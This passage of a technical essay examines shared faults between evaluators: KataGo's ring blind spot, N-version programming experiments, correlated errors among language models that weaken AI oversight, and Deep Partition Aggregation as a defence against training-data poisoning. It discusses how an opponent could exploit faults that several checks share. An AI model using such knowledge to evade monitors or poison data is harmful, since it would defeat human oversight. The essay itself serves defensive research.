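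The solver uses a neural network to decide which moves to try first, so a wrong estimate wastes time but can't make a proof wrong. In one problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner to live. After White's first move, the network gave Black a value of 0.99 out of 1. The solver still searched about 23,000 positions and proved that White lives.

Stored patterns are especially promising for shared faults, because a single proof that the opponent can capture a ring would apply to every leaf with the same stones in the relevance zone.

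But the book problems are much easier than a ring. They concern groups in a limited area, and the stones that have to survive are marked in advance. A large ring touches much of the board, so its relevance zone would probably be large and the proof slow. A program that evaluates thousands of leaves per move can't spend five minutes on each, and it would first have to identify which group to analyze. Proving that a group lives also doesn't establish who wins the game. In one problem, the faster solver saved the group with a move that the book counts as a failure because it secures less territory.

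### A second evaluator

A program could also check each leaf with a second evaluator and search further wherever the two disagree. An error then goes unnoticed only if both make it. Adding the second evaluator doesn't raise the fault count if both have the same fault, as KataGo and several other Go networks do with rings.

Engineers once hoped that developing programs separately would be enough to prevent shared faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by having 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

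Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop programs would do little to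 prevent shared faults.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points, but the specification was about the smallest circle containing them.

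When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, apparently because voting removed the errors that one program made alone and left the shared ones. This is a large improvement for random tests, but an opponent who knew the shared fault could choose only tests that trigger it.

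A weaker evaluator can therefore be a better check than a strong one if it makes different errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models and much smaller ones was 0.07.

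For rings, a short hand-written routine that counts a group's liberties and marks each stone it has visited might be a useful check. It would judge whole positions badly, but it couldn't count the same liberty twice.

A second output on the same network is less promising. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, 2026) adds an output meant to act as an independent critic and suppress overconfident moves. But the critic takes its input from the same layers as the policy output, and its early training uses games that KataGo generated. If those layers represent a ring wrongly, or the KataGo games contain the same misjudgment, both outputs may be wrong.

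### Separate training data

A developer can sometimes limit how far a fault spreads, without identifying it, by training models on separate data. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) does this for attacks that tamper with an image classifier's training data. It splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

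A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a group based only on that example's content. Adding or removing an example therefore can't move any other example to a different group. A poisoned example can affect only one group, the classifier trained on that group, and that classifier's vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an image, 35 for "cat" and 15 for "dog". Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote from cat to dog, which reduces the 20-vote lead by two. Nine added examples can't change the result, whatever they contain, and a tenth could at most produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group.

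Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on a standard set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on small color photographs. Each classifier learns from a small share of the data, so the need for accuracy limits the number of groups.

In the fault count, each poisoned example is a fault whose label can appear on only one voter. The data split enforces the labels, so nobody has to guess them.

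The guarantee doesn't cover a fault that networks would learn from every group of training data. If rings are rare in the whole collection of games, they are rare in each group, and every network may learn the same shortcut without any attacker. The guarantee also covers only changes to the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the assumption that an attacker can't succeed by changing the test inputs alone, but an opponent can do so by steering the game.

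With self-play, a poisoned game could influence later games that end up in every group. To preserve the guarantee, each voter would need its own separate self-play from the start. That would multiply the compute needed for training, and the networks might still all learn the same shortcut.

### A test on recorded games

Researchers could measure how much the ordinary count misses by using games that KataGo has already lost to the ring attack.

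1. Take the position just before the losing move, search it with a fixed number of visits, and save every leaf and its value.
2. Find how many leaf values would have to change for another move to have the highest average, and how many to bring the chosen move's estimated chance of winning below 50%.
3. In each saved leaf, change one or two stones so that the ring is no longer closed, and run the network again. Put the new values into the same tree.
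4. Make the same edit in the original position and search it from the start, because the new values would also lead the search to different leaves.

The two counts in the second step can differ greatly. In the earlier example, the network scores all 400 leaves at 0.99 if the program plays elsewhere and at 0.98 if it defends its ring. Changing five leaf values could reverse the choice, but lowering the estimated chance of winning after playing elsewhere below 50% would take 198 changes. A count as low as five isn't specific to this error, because many moves look almost equally good in any position that the program evaluates as won. The comparison should therefore include ordinary positions in which KataGo also estimates a 99% chance of winning.

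The third step labels the leaves for the fault count. A leaf gets the ring label if breaking the ring moves its value across the threshold. If the new values alone give another move the higher average, one fault covered a whole conspiracy, so the fault count was 1 however many leaves it affected. If the program still prefers the losing move, the ring isn't enough to explain the mistake.

The edit must leave the correct result unchanged. A solver could help confirm this, since changing stones outside a relevance zone can't affect the proof, though an edit inside the zone would need a new proof. Researchers should also try edits of the same size that leave the ring closed, in case KataGo is sensitive to small changes in general.

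Knight and Leveson could isolate a fault more easily, because they had corrected every fault they found and could switch each correction on or off separately. Nobody knows how to switch off the ring fault inside KataGo's network, so the test has to remove the ring from the board instead. The test can only examine faults that someone already suspects, because otherwise nobody would know which stones to change.
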